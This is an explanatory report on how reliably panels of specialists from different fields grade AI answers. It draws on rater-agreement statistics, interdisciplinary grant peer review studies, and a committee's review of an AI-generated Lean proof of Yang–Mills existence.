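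In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts rated diagnoses and treatments from AI models and from doctors, with ICCs from 0.75 to 0.94. These ICCs describe the average of all five experts' scores, in which individual errors partly cancel out, so they can't be compared directly with the previous study's results, which they seem to contradict. If one rater has a reliability of r, the average of k similar raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). We can use this formula to compare the two studies.

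| Raters and subject | One rater | Average of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Five pathologists, explanations from their best-agreed model | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Three clinicians, explanations from their best-agreed model | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Five experts in Chinese medicine, instructions for taking a medicine | 0.37 (calculated) | 0.75 |
| Five experts in Chinese medicine, Western diagnosis | 0.76 (calculated) | 0.94 |

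The experts in Chinese medicine still agreed more, but the gap is smaller than it appears from the published figures. By the same formula, it would take about 25 pathologists to bring the average up to 0.8.

An ICC also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If one model's 23 explanations are all about equally good, the raters have almost no real differences to detect, and the ICC will be low even if their scores are never more than a point apart. In the Chinese medicine study, experts agreed more about the AI models' work than about the doctors', with ICCs for Western diagnosis of 0.96 for the models and 0.82 for the doctors. This may be because the models varied more in quality than the doctors did.

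Averaging ratings makes them more reliable only when the raters judge the same thing, so it doesn't help when each member of a composite panel grades only their own part.

### Within a specialty and between specialties

Suppose two hydrogeologists and two engineers score the same advice about the well from 0 to 10. Here are two ways their scores could turn out.

| | Hydrogeologists | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
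| The fields disagree | 3, 4 | 7, 8 |
| Individuals disagree | 3, 8 | 4, 7 |

In the first row, people in the same field are one point apart and the two fields' averages are four points apart. In the second, both fields average 5.5 and all the disagreement is within each field. A panel with one hydrogeologist and one engineer could record a 3 and a 7 in either case. To distinguish the two cases, evaluators need at least two people from each field to grade the same answers, and enough answers to rule out coincidence.

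Few studies meet these conditions. Philipp and colleagues had ten physicians grade the same answers, but eight of them work in neurology departments, so the results mainly show how much neurologists agree. HealthBench used physicians from many specialties, but its published grades don't include each physician's specialty. Borgohain and Mariathas guessed it from the kind of question each physician graded most often. They found that physicians disagreed no more or less when grading in their guessed specialty, but that specialty covered on average only 42% of a physician's grading. They consider the test too weak to rule out a difference.

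Physicians split on 21% of items about family medicine and 24% of items about emergency medicine, and disagreement rates did not differ significantly between any two topics. These rates measure disagreement among whoever graded each topic, so they don't show whether a family doctor and an emergency doctor would reach different verdicts on the same answer.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), seven experts in oncology, pathology, virology and related fields appraised published research instead of AI answers. Three of them read each of 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer, and at least two chose the same option on 92% of the multiple-choice questions. The researchers describe this as strong agreement, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34.

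The 92% is less impressive than it sounds because raters often agree by chance. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of three people always agree. On a question with four options, such as whether a paper supported a criterion, refuted it, left it uncertain or did not examine it, at least two of three would agree 62.5% of the time by guessing. The alpha may understate agreement, because with three raters a single different answer has a large effect on it. Experts directly contradicted each other, with one thinking the evidence supported a criterion and another thinking it refuted it, on only 4 of 336 questions. The study reports agreement only for the group as a whole, so we can't tell whether the disagreements followed the experts' fields.

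The experts' written answers may be more relevant to a mixed panel. When the researchers asked which aspects of a paper's methods mattered most, the answers overlapped little but did not contradict each other. Experts noticed things that others had left out, so together they gave a fuller appraisal. This counts as poor agreement on a measure of overlap, but it is what the town hopes to get from inviting three professions.

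In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which AI models play different medical specialists, write separate opinions on a difficult case and then agree on a joint report. Six physicians, each with experience in several neighbouring specialties, graded the results for 110 cases, and each case was assessed from the standpoint of three specialties. The physicians also rated whether the AI panel had included the right specialties. However, unless two physicians grade the same case from the standpoint of cardiology, for example, there is no way to tell whether an objection reflects that specialty or one physician's personal view.

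The study by Kawai and colleagues can separate disagreement between professions from disagreement within them, because several pathologists and several clinicians rated every explanation. One model, a version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before answering, received higher ratings from the pathologists than from the clinicians. This gap might reflect a real difference between the professions. Pathologists may have looked mainly at whether the explanation was correct, and clinicians at whether someone outside pathology could use it. But there were only three clinicians, and the raters within each group agreed so little that one harsh clinician might have produced the gap. The researchers did not test whether the gap was larger than chance would produce.

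*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) comes closer to testing whether expertise in the right field changes a verdict. It compared the scores that evaluators who knew a case's specialty and those who did not gave to the same AI and human diagnoses. Specialists gave slightly lower scores on average, but the differences were not statistically significant. On three of the cases, evaluators disagreed strongly about which diagnoses were better.

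*Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025) also suggests that reviewers may have applied a stricter standard to the subject they knew best. Most of them specialized in internal medicine, and the AI's answers received relatively poor ratings on internal medicine cases. But the AI may equally have been worse at those cases, since an earlier study also found low diagnostic accuracy in internal medicine.

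Both results are weak, but they suggest that experts grade answers in their own field somewhat more harshly. This is compatible with the finding that surgeons favour surgery. An engineer could be more willing than a toxicologist to recommend a filter and still be the first to notice that the AI has chosen a bad one. If so, the engineer's low score should count for more than the toxicologist's high one.

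### Agreement and correctness

Specialists can agree on a verdict that is wrong. In the German study, an outdated flashcard could have misled all ten physicians in the same way, which would have raised their agreement.

Specialists in many fields wrote the questions and official answers for Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI models. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked a sample of the chemistry and biology questions in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong* (2025). It estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the official answers, so a model that answered those questions correctly would have been marked wrong. The exam's reviewers did not have to verify a question writer's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

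The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, scored models on it in October 2026. Refining a test this way is practical when one specialist with enough time can check each question. When a question spans several fields, a second reviewer may be no more able than the first to find the error.

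Low agreement is just as hard to interpret, because a legitimate difference in standards lowers kappa the same way a careless mistake does. Borgohain and Mariathas found slightly more disagreement on HealthBench criteria that required a value judgment than on factual ones, though the type of criterion explained only about 1% of the variation.

Evaluators can settle some differences in standards before grading. Bokov and colleagues made a rule for reports that contain an invented fact of clinical importance, such as a test result the patient never had. Such a report gets 0 out of 3 for factual accuracy and at most 1 on any criterion that relied on the invention. Without the rule, one physician might forgive the error because the rest of the report was excellent, while another might fail everything. The rule makes their scores more alike by requiring both to use the stricter standard.

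When no standard has been set beforehand, the graders' reasons are the best evidence of what they disagreed about. GDPval's graders wrote detailed justifications for their choices, which the researchers used to classify why an AI model's work lost a comparison, such as ignored instructions, poor formatting or factual errors. The same justifications could show whether two graders disagreed about a fact or cared about different things.

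The usual way of resolving disagreements between graders hides that they disagreed. For most of their questions, Philipp and colleagues had two physicians grade each answer. On 2,770 of 18,000 answers, there was no majority because the physicians disagreed or abstained. A tenth physician then graded these and settled 92% of them. Almost every answer ended up with a label, but a label of "correct" doesn't show whether the vote was two to one or two to none. The researchers kept the individual ratings in the dataset, so anyone who trains or tests a model on it can still check.

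## What does interdisciplinary peer review show about mixed panels?

Research funders have run panels of specialists from different fields for decades, and many have kept their reviewers' scores. In peer review, other researchers read and rate a scientist's grant application, and often then meet to discuss it. Journals also use peer review to choose manuscripts, usually without a meeting. A project on how drought spreads a pollutant might need a hydrologist, a chemist and an epidemiologist to review it, so a funder has to organise its reviewers much as the town does its panel for the contaminated well.

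### How closely reviewers agree

One reviewer's score is usually a poor guide to another's. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, where reviewers score each application from 1 to 7. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single review and for the average of all the reviews an application received. Most of these funders used three to five reviews per application. The last column shows how many reviewers would be needed for the average to reach an ICC of 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

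| Funder | One review | Average of all reviews | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Austrian Science Fund | 0.26 | 0.50 | 9 (calculated) |
| Research Council of Norway | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

Foundation Dam has the lowest ICC in the table because its applications all received fairly similar scores, yet its reviewers' scores were closer together than those at the other three Norwegian funders. High agreement can also mislead, because reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will agree without distinguishing between them. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among reviewers for a large European Union programme, but suggests that this may partly reflect the high quality of the proposals.

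Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing differences in reviewers' general strictness or leniency would reduce their disagreement by only about 1.5%. Individual physicians' strictness similarly mattered little in HealthBench. A trial at Foundation Dam, reported in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021), gave consistent results. It randomly assigned 42 reviewers to receive either reports comparing their own scoring with the committee's or only general information. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal fell from 2.2 to 1.9 in the first group and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the second, so the personal reports made no detectable difference.

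Expertise did not increase agreement among reviewers either. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, though they had predicted the opposite. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* also found slightly larger gaps between the scores of reviewers with more expertise. Experts may notice problems on which informed people differ, and funders may send them the most complex applications. If the town hired non-specialists to grade the toxicology, they might agree more but tell it less about whether the water was safe.

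Familiarity with the particular task seems to help. *Does reviewing experience reduce disagreement in proposals evaluation?* (Seeber, Vlegels and colleagues, 2021) examined 52,488 proposals to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions, the successor to the European programme above, and 1,939 to COST, a programme for research networks. Reviewers who had worked on earlier rounds of the same scheme gave scores closer to the average for each proposal. Experience of reviewing for other schemes had no effect. In one fellowship scheme, disagreement also dropped markedly among reviewers who handled more than 13 proposals in a round. Reviewers may have learned what the criteria meant and what a typical proposal looked like, or they may have learned to give the scores that colleagues expected. The study measured only distance from the average, with no independent measure of quality. Even so, it suggests that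 the town should keep the same specialists from one batch of answers to the next, and should not assume that someone who has graded for other projects needs no practice.

### What discussion changes

Discussion brings the members of a panel into agreement, but a second panel may still reach a different verdict. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested this by giving four panels the same work. They divided 42 cancer researchers who had reviewed for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) among the panels, so that each had a similar spread of expertise. The panels drew on a pool of 25 real NIH applications, with names removed, of which 16 had won funding at the first attempt and nine had not.

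The panels followed the NIH's procedure. Three reviewers with relevant expertise read each application and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then spent about 15 minutes discussing each application in the half with the best average scores. After each discussion, the three reviewers announced their final scores, and everyone else on the panel scored the application too. Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance.

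| | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Three reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Agreement among members of the same panel rose from almost none to a fair amount, while agreement between panels fell to slightly below chance. The procedure produced some of the agreement within panels, because the NIH expects other panel members to score within the range set by the three reviewers and to announce any score outside it.

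Reviewers in two panels gave one application the same average score, 3.0, before they met, but the panels' final scores differed. In the first panel, all three reviewers were ready to settle on a 4 after the discussion. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that a 4 was a very good score, and all three changed to a 5. The second panel's average was still 3.0 at the end. Pier and colleagues counted 71 moments in the four meetings when someone justified or challenged a score in this way, as each panel worked out for itself what the numbers meant.

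Discussion can increase agreement within panels while reducing it between them. Suppose each reviewer's first score contains an independent error. When a panel averages three scores, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error of the average is 58% of one reviewer's (1 / √3). If discussion leads all three to adopt one member's opinion, they agree perfectly, but their average contains that member's full error. Two such panels end up about 1.7 times as far apart as they began. In the experiment, two or more panels discussed each of 12 applications, and the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.71 points to 1.31, a factor of 1.8.

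That match may be partly due to chance. The increase narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Panels also discussed only the applications they had scored well, so these 12 had done well in at least two panels and their first averages were already close together. Almost any revision would have spread them out. *When zero may not be zero* raises a related problem with the coefficients. Using data from the full range of applications to two American organisations, it shows that agreement calculated only from high-quality proposals will often be zero, because those proposals differ so little.

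The experiment is therefore better evidence that discussion failed to increase agreement between panels than that it reduced it. An earlier Finnish experiment, which Pier and colleagues cite, supports the more modest conclusion. It randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 applications, and discussion did not make the scores more reliable. Discussion may also affect final decisions less than these figures suggest. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, some studies estimate that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line.

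The same research group later looked at reviewers' written comments. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that individual reviewers consistently turned strengths and weaknesses into scores, but that different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. The two toxicologists differed in a similar way when they used the ten-point scale. A panel can deal with this difference by agreeing on what each score means. If the town runs several panels, it has to settle those meanings for all of them in advance, or each panel will invent its own.

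When three specialists discuss an answer and then all give it a 7, their scores may be closer to one opinion than three. Hesselberg and colleagues say that sending the same applications to independent panels is the most direct way to find out how reliable panel decisions are, but that it is usually too expensive. The town could do this for a small random sample of answers to learn how often its labels depend on which panel did the grading.

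### When two fields score the same work

Studies of AI answers rarely show whether experts disagree more between fields than within them. The Research Excellence Framework (REF), which the UK uses to assess its universities' research, provides a rough estimate for research articles. In the 2021 round, researchers submitted their work to 34 units, each covering a broad subject. Two assessors in a unit agreed on a score for each article on a four-point scale. An article whose co-authors belonged to different departments could go to two units, which scored it separately.

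In *Does the perceived quality of interdisciplinary research vary between fields?*, Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2023) examined 8,015 articles that more than one unit had scored. They estimated that two units gave the same article the same score 53% of the time, compared with 70% when a single unit scored an article twice. Some units also tended to give the same articles higher scores than other units did. If the town's specialists behaved similarly, an answer's label would depend noticeably on which profession graded it.

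The 17-point gap is uncertain. Assessors could sometimes notice that an article had been submitted twice and compare scores, but nobody knows how often they did. Both estimates depend on assumptions about this, and Thelwall and colleagues call their conclusions "tenuous". If assessors compared scores more often within a unit than between units, the true gap is smaller. Some of the articles were also not interdisciplinary, since co-authors in two departments can write an article that belongs to one field.

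Reviewers from different fields may give different scores partly because they look for different things. The REF panel for health and life sciences gives credit for the scale and logistical difficulty of a study, so an international repeat of an earlier trial might score well there and poorly in the humanities. *Gender and disciplinary differences in grant proposal peer review*, a study of 39,280 review reports, found that reviewers addressed the funder's criteria but varied considerably in how much attention they gave them. It warns that this variation could make reviews hard to compare when a panel covers several disciplines.

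To protect articles that cross fields, the REF requires them to meet the standards of originality and significance in at least one of their fields, but not all. This is reasonable for research, where a medical study can be important even if its statistics are routine. The same rule would be dangerous for judging whether advice is correct, because advice about the well that combined excellent engineering with bad toxicology would pass.

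### Do reviewers mark down work that crosses fields?

Many researchers believe that review panels disadvantage interdisciplinary proposals. Seeber and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Bromham and colleagues from 2016, in which such proposals were less likely to win funding. A panel with the same tendency would give an AI answer a less favourable label for covering several fields, even when every part of the answer was right.

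Interdisciplinary proposals could have a lower success rate because they are weaker, rather than because reviewers are unfair. Combining fields is difficult, and applicants may use methods they only half understand. Reviewers could also be reacting to something that often accompanies interdisciplinary work. Seeber and colleagues mention one study in which reviewers gave lower scores to applicants from a different scientific domain, and another in which they were biased against novel proposals in medicine. A sound proposal that crossed fields could suffer from both.

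The most detailed evidence comes from journals. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Topic and Knowledge-Base Interdisciplinarity in Manuscripts Submitted to Physical Science Journals*, studied 128,950 manuscripts submitted to 62 journals between 2018 and 2022, including rejected ones. They measured how widely a manuscript's subject labels ranged across fields (topic interdisciplinarity) and how widely the works it cited did (knowledge-base interdisciplinarity). The table shows how outcomes changed with an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much manuscripts typically differ from the average, in each type of interdisciplinarity.

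| Increase of one standard deviation | Chance of acceptance | Chance of a positive review |
|---|---|---|
| Interdisciplinary topic | −1.2 percentage points | −0.4 percentage points |
| Interdisciplinary knowledge base | +0.9 percentage points | +0.7 percentage points |

Interdisciplinary topics were associated with less success and interdisciplinary knowledge bases with more, so a study that combined the two into one measure might have found almost no association. The penalty on interdisciplinary topics was smaller when the knowledge base was also interdisciplinary. Xiang and colleagues suggest that a topic spanning several fields runs into conflicting disciplinary standards, while varied references reflect a larger pool of useful information. The drop in acceptance was larger than the drop in positive reviews, so editors may be responsible for some of it.

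The manuscripts with interdisciplinary topics may have been worse. The analysis took account of the journal, the number of authors and references, and the authors' previous publications and citations, but not the quality of the manuscript itself. Both kinds of interdisciplinarity were associated with better outcomes at journals that the publisher classed as interdisciplinary or covering several subjects, but with worse outcomes at journals devoted to one discipline. If the work were generally weaker, it should have struggled at both types of journal. However, authors may have sent their better interdisciplinary manuscripts to the interdisciplinary journals, and a specialist journal may reject a good paper because it is outside its field.

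There is probably a penalty in some settings, but in this study it was small and depended on who was judging. A toxicologist could react the same way to an AI answer about the well, regarding three paragraphs on groundwater as padding. Asking the toxicologist to grade only the toxicology would prevent that, but it would leave the connections between the parts unexamined.

### How panels decide whom to believe

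In a mixed panel, most members cannot judge most of the evidence. In *Beyond blind faith*, Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow (2006) studied how panel members deal with this. They conducted 81 interviews about 12 panels that awarded fellowships in the humanities and social sciences. Most of the interviews took place within days or weeks of the panels' decisions. Forty-nine of the interviewees were panel members, including historians, literary scholars, sociologists and economists. The others were chairs and staff of the competitions.

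Panel members described informal rules for judging proposals. They judged each proposal first by the standards of its own discipline, deferred to the colleague who knew that discipline best, and accepted that other fields could have legitimate methods unlike their own. Experts therefore had more influence than non-experts, and they tried to persuade the rest of the panel that they were being impartial. The NIH formalizes a similar deference by expecting most of the panel to score within the range set by the three reviewers who read the application closely.

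Deference works well when a proposal belongs to one discipline, because the person with the knowledge makes the decision, but the right approach is less clear when it belongs to two. An art historian told Lamont and colleagues that traditional art historians dismiss a student who combines art history with anthropology as a "closet anthropologist", while anthropologists don't take the work seriously because its framework comes from the arts. A panel that deferred to both experts would reject the student. In the well example, deference could instead let an error through. The engineer might assume that the hydrogeologist had considered the drought, while the hydrogeologist assumed that anything to do with the filter was the engineer's job.

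Several panel members had their own ways of judging proposals that crossed fields. A specialist on China wanted experts in the relevant discipline to approve a proposal before asking whether it would be useful to anyone else, which gives each expert a veto before the panel considers the work as a whole. A professor of English said that literary scholars would normally ask whether a reading of a sonnet was subtle and accurate, but that with interdisciplinary work they asked whether the argument was plausible and persuasive and how it used evidence. Lamont and colleagues found that panel members worried about this kind of looseness. Such looseness would be a serious weakness in grading AI answers, which can be persuasive even when they are wrong.

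Every panel member interviewed believed that the panel had picked the most deserving proposals. Their confidence is weak evidence that it had, because panel members see only their own panel's discussion. In the experiment by Pier and colleagues, none of the NIH reviewers could tell that another panel had reached a different verdict on the same application. Panel members may also have described their decisions in the interviews differently from how they made them.

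Oxley (2025), in *Partial and particularistic*, observed panels and interviewed their members at a wide variety of funders. Individual reviewers tended to assess only part of an interdisciplinary proposal. They also leaned towards "cognitive particularism", a preference for research like their own, similar to that of the surgeons who rated surgery more highly than other doctors did. Oxley's exploratory results suggest that panel discussion and the funder's rules can preserve or even strengthen these tendencies, although combining members' views might be expected to correct them. Deference would help explain this, because members who leave each part of a proposal to its expert have no reason to question that expert's preferences.

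Changing who sits on a panel can change the outcome, although it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from the new members' knowledge. *Peer review of health research funding proposals* describes a national funder that added patients and other non-scientists to its panels for a second phase of review. Only 13 of the top 25 proposals after that phase had been in the top 25 before it. The new members seemed to score more critically than the scientists, and some participants felt there was a hierarchy among the reviewers. But the study had no comparison group, and a second round with more scientists might also have reshuffled the list, because scores vary so much between reviewers.

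### Reviewing the combination itself

Even a panel that covers every relevant discipline may have nobody who examines how the disciplines fit together. Bammer (2016), in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, argues that reviewers from single disciplines may be poorly equipped to judge how a proposal plans to integrate its parts. If so, adding more such reviewers would not help much. Bammer also points out that there are different kinds of interdisciplinary research, which may need different kinds of review.

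Lyall and King (2013), in *International good practice in the peer review of interdisciplinary research*, open with a British researcher's complaint that funders "look for the single disciplinary weakness rather than the interdisciplinary strength". They examined more than 20 funders' published guidelines. In one collection covering 19 agencies, only three gave detailed instructions for reviewing interdisciplinary proposals, and eight did not mention the subject.

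Staff at the Australian Research Council identify proposals that need assessors from more than one of its selection panels. The Research Foundation Flanders first checks whether a proposal is really interdisciplinary, then gives the panel's chair more preliminary reports. Both measures help ensure that the right specialists read the proposal, but, although a good chair might judge whether its parts fit together, neither measure assigns anyone to do so.

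The Swiss National Science Foundation went further after noticing that interdisciplinary proposals had a much lower success rate than others. Following a two-year trial, it set up a separate committee for them in 2008. Two or three members came from the foundation's ordinary divisions and six from outside. The foundation chose them for their interdisciplinary backgrounds and gave them a special briefing. At least two external experts reviewed each proposal, so the committee could concentrate on the proposal's interdisciplinary aspects.

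This resembles having specialists report to a chair, except that several people share the chair's role and know that their task is to examine the connections. For the well, the equivalent would be someone with experience of both groundwater and water treatment who read the three specialists' reports and looked for claims none of them had checked. The success rate of interdisciplinary proposals is a poor test of such a committee, since it could rise either because the committee understood the proposals better or because people with interdisciplinary careers were more lenient towards them.

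UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British public research funder, commissioned a broader review from outside researchers. *Review of peer review* (2023) lists the assessment of interdisciplinary research among the known problems of peer review. It draws on published research, 22 interviews and a survey of UKRI's staff to examine 38 changes that funders can make to the usual process. It concludes that none of them works everywhere, and recommends designing the review process separately for each funding scheme.

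Several of the 38 could be adapted for grading AI answers. Under a "wildcard" rule, each panel member can guarantee funding for one proposal, whatever the others think. This protects a proposal whose value only one expert can see. The town has more reason to worry about bad answers getting through, so it might instead let one specialist's objection hold an answer back for further checks. Another option is a moderation panel, whose members may use only what the external reviewers have written, not their own expertise. That would limit the influence of a dominant chair, but it would also prevent a member from raising the drought if no reviewer had mentioned it. UKRI's review describes moderation panels as under-researched.

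### How grant proposals differ from AI answers

Reviewers of a grant proposal have to predict whether the work will succeed and decide how much it would matter, and competent reviewers can reasonably disagree. Even years later, a funder usually can't find out what the rejected projects would have achieved. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a recent literature review that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

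Many AI answers contain claims that are already right or wrong. For example, an engineer with the right figures can calculate whether the carbon filter can hold back the pollutant at drought concentrations. Specialists should be able to agree more about such claims than about the promise of a research project, so the low ICCs from grant review may underestimate their agreement. Other parts of the advice, such as how much remaining risk the town should accept, are more like a research proposal.

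Reviewers agree least about good proposals, which funders also have to choose between because they cannot pay for them all. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81% to 82% of the weaker applications, but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. This was partly because the best applications were close to the cut-off, so a small difference in scores could put two reviewers on opposite sides. GDPval's graders likewise agreed most about the weaker models' work.

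Reviewers may also have different motives from the town's specialists. A scientist who reviews a grant proposal may be judging a competitor or helping to decide whether their own field grows. The specialists have less at stake in an AI answer, though they may still favour familiar methods.

Developers can run experiments that are very difficult for funders, because people can check the outcomes of some AI answers. They could collect past cases in which a town reopened a well and the results were recorded. An AI system would give advice using only the information available at the time, and two separate panels would grade it before and after discussion. Comparing the grades with the outcomes would help show whether discussion made the panels more accurate or only made their members agree, and whether specialists were more likely to reject sound advice when it crossed fields.

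## Who checks the claims that join two fields?

Suppose the AI's advice about the contaminated well rests on three statements, and a different specialist confirms each one. All three specialists can be right about their own statements and still approve advice that would make people ill.

| Specialist | Statement | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogeologist | In an average year, the well water contains 20 micrograms of the pollutant per litre | Yes |
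| Engineer | The filter removes 90% of the pollutant | Yes |
| Toxicologist | Water with up to 5 micrograms per litre is safe to drink | Yes |

In an average year, the filtered water contains 2 micrograms of the contaminant per litre, far below the limit. In a drought, the concentration rises to 60 in the well and 6 in the filtered water. The filtered water is then unsafe to drink, although none of the specialists made a mistake.

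The hydrogeologist may know that the concentration can reach 60 but has no reason to mention it. At 50, the 10% that passes through the filter reaches the toxicologist's limit. The arithmetic is easy, but no one is responsible for combining the engineer's figure with the toxicologist's to find that threshold, and then asking the hydrogeologist whether the well ever exceeds it.

Vague wording can hide the same error. If the AI writes that the filter suits "the concentration in the well", the hydrogeologist may take this to mean the yearly average, and the engineer may take it to mean the highest level the filter will face. They then approve the same sentence after checking different claims.

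A panel can't examine every combination of fields. Three specialists form three pairs, six form 15, and some claims need three fields at once. Somebody has to decide which connections matter, and Bammer suspects that reviewers from single disciplines are poorly equipped to do that.

These connections are usually hard to study separately, because the parts they join may contain errors too. Mathematics is an exception, since a computer can check every step of a proof. In autumn 2026, a committee reviewed an AI proof whose steps a computer had checked, and most of the remaining work concerned a connection between mathematics and physics.

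### The Yang–Mills committee

Yang–Mills theory, which the physicists Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954, is a type of theory that describes every fundamental force of nature except gravity. According to OpenAI's theorem, the quantum version without matter particles exists in four dimensions, meaning that mathematicians can define it exactly, without the approximations physicists use.

Few people could judge such a proof. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), explains that most physicists did not know enough mathematics to work on the problem and most mathematicians did not know enough physics. The blogger had also expected any solution to cause arguments, because people in the field disagreed about which assumptions were acceptable.

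OpenAI announced the result on 26 October 2026. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the manuscripts. The physicist David Gross chaired the group for this result. According to the *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, published by the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics, the existence of Yang–Mills theory was one part of a larger result about the Standard Model of particle physics.

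The committee had five members, whose backgrounds 4gravitons describes.

| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| David Gross (chair) | Nobel prizewinner for a discovery about Yang–Mills theory, but not known for this kind of mathematics |
| Arthur Jaffe | Major figure in making such theories mathematically consistent |
| Michael Douglas | Has followed progress on this problem for twenty years |
| Igor Klebanov | Mathematically skilled physicist with no known direct connection to the problem |
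| Nikita Nekrasov | Mathematically skilled physicist with no known direct connection to the problem |

Their knowledge overlaps far more than that of the town's three specialists. Jaffe specializes in the connection between the physics and the mathematics, and nobody on the town's panel specializes in how its fields connect.

The committee published its working rules as it went along. In their second statement, on 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*) said they were checking that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that the computer version of the proof agreed with the written one. They promised to announce any release a full day in advance. In their fourth statement, on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues added that they wanted a policy they could apply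 to anyone, not only to OpenAI. Other researchers had sent them work on the same problem, and the committee said it would publish an assessment of any submission it chose to review.

### What the proof checker settled

OpenAI had supplied a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The definitions, the theorem and the proof are all written as code, and a core program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the theorem. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, once a proof passes, nobody needs to read it to know that the theorem follows. This saved the committee a lot of work, since the written version was 1,147 pages long.

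Lean could not settle what Douglas and colleagues call the hard question, "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

For a simpler example, suppose someone announces a method for drawing a square, but the formal theorem is only that the method produces a shape with four equal sides. The proof may be perfect, but a diamond without right angles also has four equal sides. A reviewer who notices this can add a test that the corners are right angles. If the shape passes, the method was right and only the theorem was too weak.

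To notice the gap, the committee had to know which properties a theory needs to be Yang–Mills theory and whether the code expressed them. A Lean expert who knew no physics would have seen a valid proof of an impressive theorem, and a physicist who could not follow the formal statement would have had to trust OpenAI's description of it.

### Credit and the dispute over release

The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work that the construction builds on. Lean can't detect this, because the validity of a step doesn't depend on who thought of it first. Credit matters to a review panel for fairness, and also because the people who developed a method are often the best ones to check how an AI has used it.

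The committee's decision to withhold the proof while checking it annoyed many people. On 5 November, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that mathematicians were pressing for its release, and that the committee hoped to publish the Lean version the following week and the written pages later. Lausson's second article, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*, described weeks of frustration before the committee announced the release on 9 November. Part of the material was still missing at that point.

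Douglas and colleagues acknowledge good arguments on both sides, but they believe their findings justify holding such material for a short, fixed period, so that a group like theirs can release it with an account of what it establishes. Preprint servers, where scientists post papers before peer review, already hold submissions for a few days while moderators look at them. But while the material is held, nobody outside the committee can look for faults. A committee of five may lack the one specialist who would notice a problem, and that person can't volunteer if the proof is secret.

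On 25 November the committee changed its policy. It still thought a check before release was valuable, but concluded that the group applying such a rule should not set it. It wants physicists to discuss the matter openly, preferably under a professional society, and until they have, it will not delay any release. The same day, it published all the remaining OpenAI material it had, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems it already knew about. It also plans to recruit more experts.

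The town could also mark the drought claim "unassessed" so that nobody assumes it has passed a check. But the town has a stronger reason than mathematicians do to hold advice back, because residents who follow faulty advice may drink contaminated water, while mathematicians who read a faulty proof lose some time.

### What machine checking leaves for people

A panel with a proof checker no longer needs someone to verify each step, but it still needs someone who understands both the formal statement and the claim in ordinary language to compare them. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, sets out a series of tests for people who want to know what a Lean proof shows, particularly when an AI has written it.

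Buzzard's first test is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks correct but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

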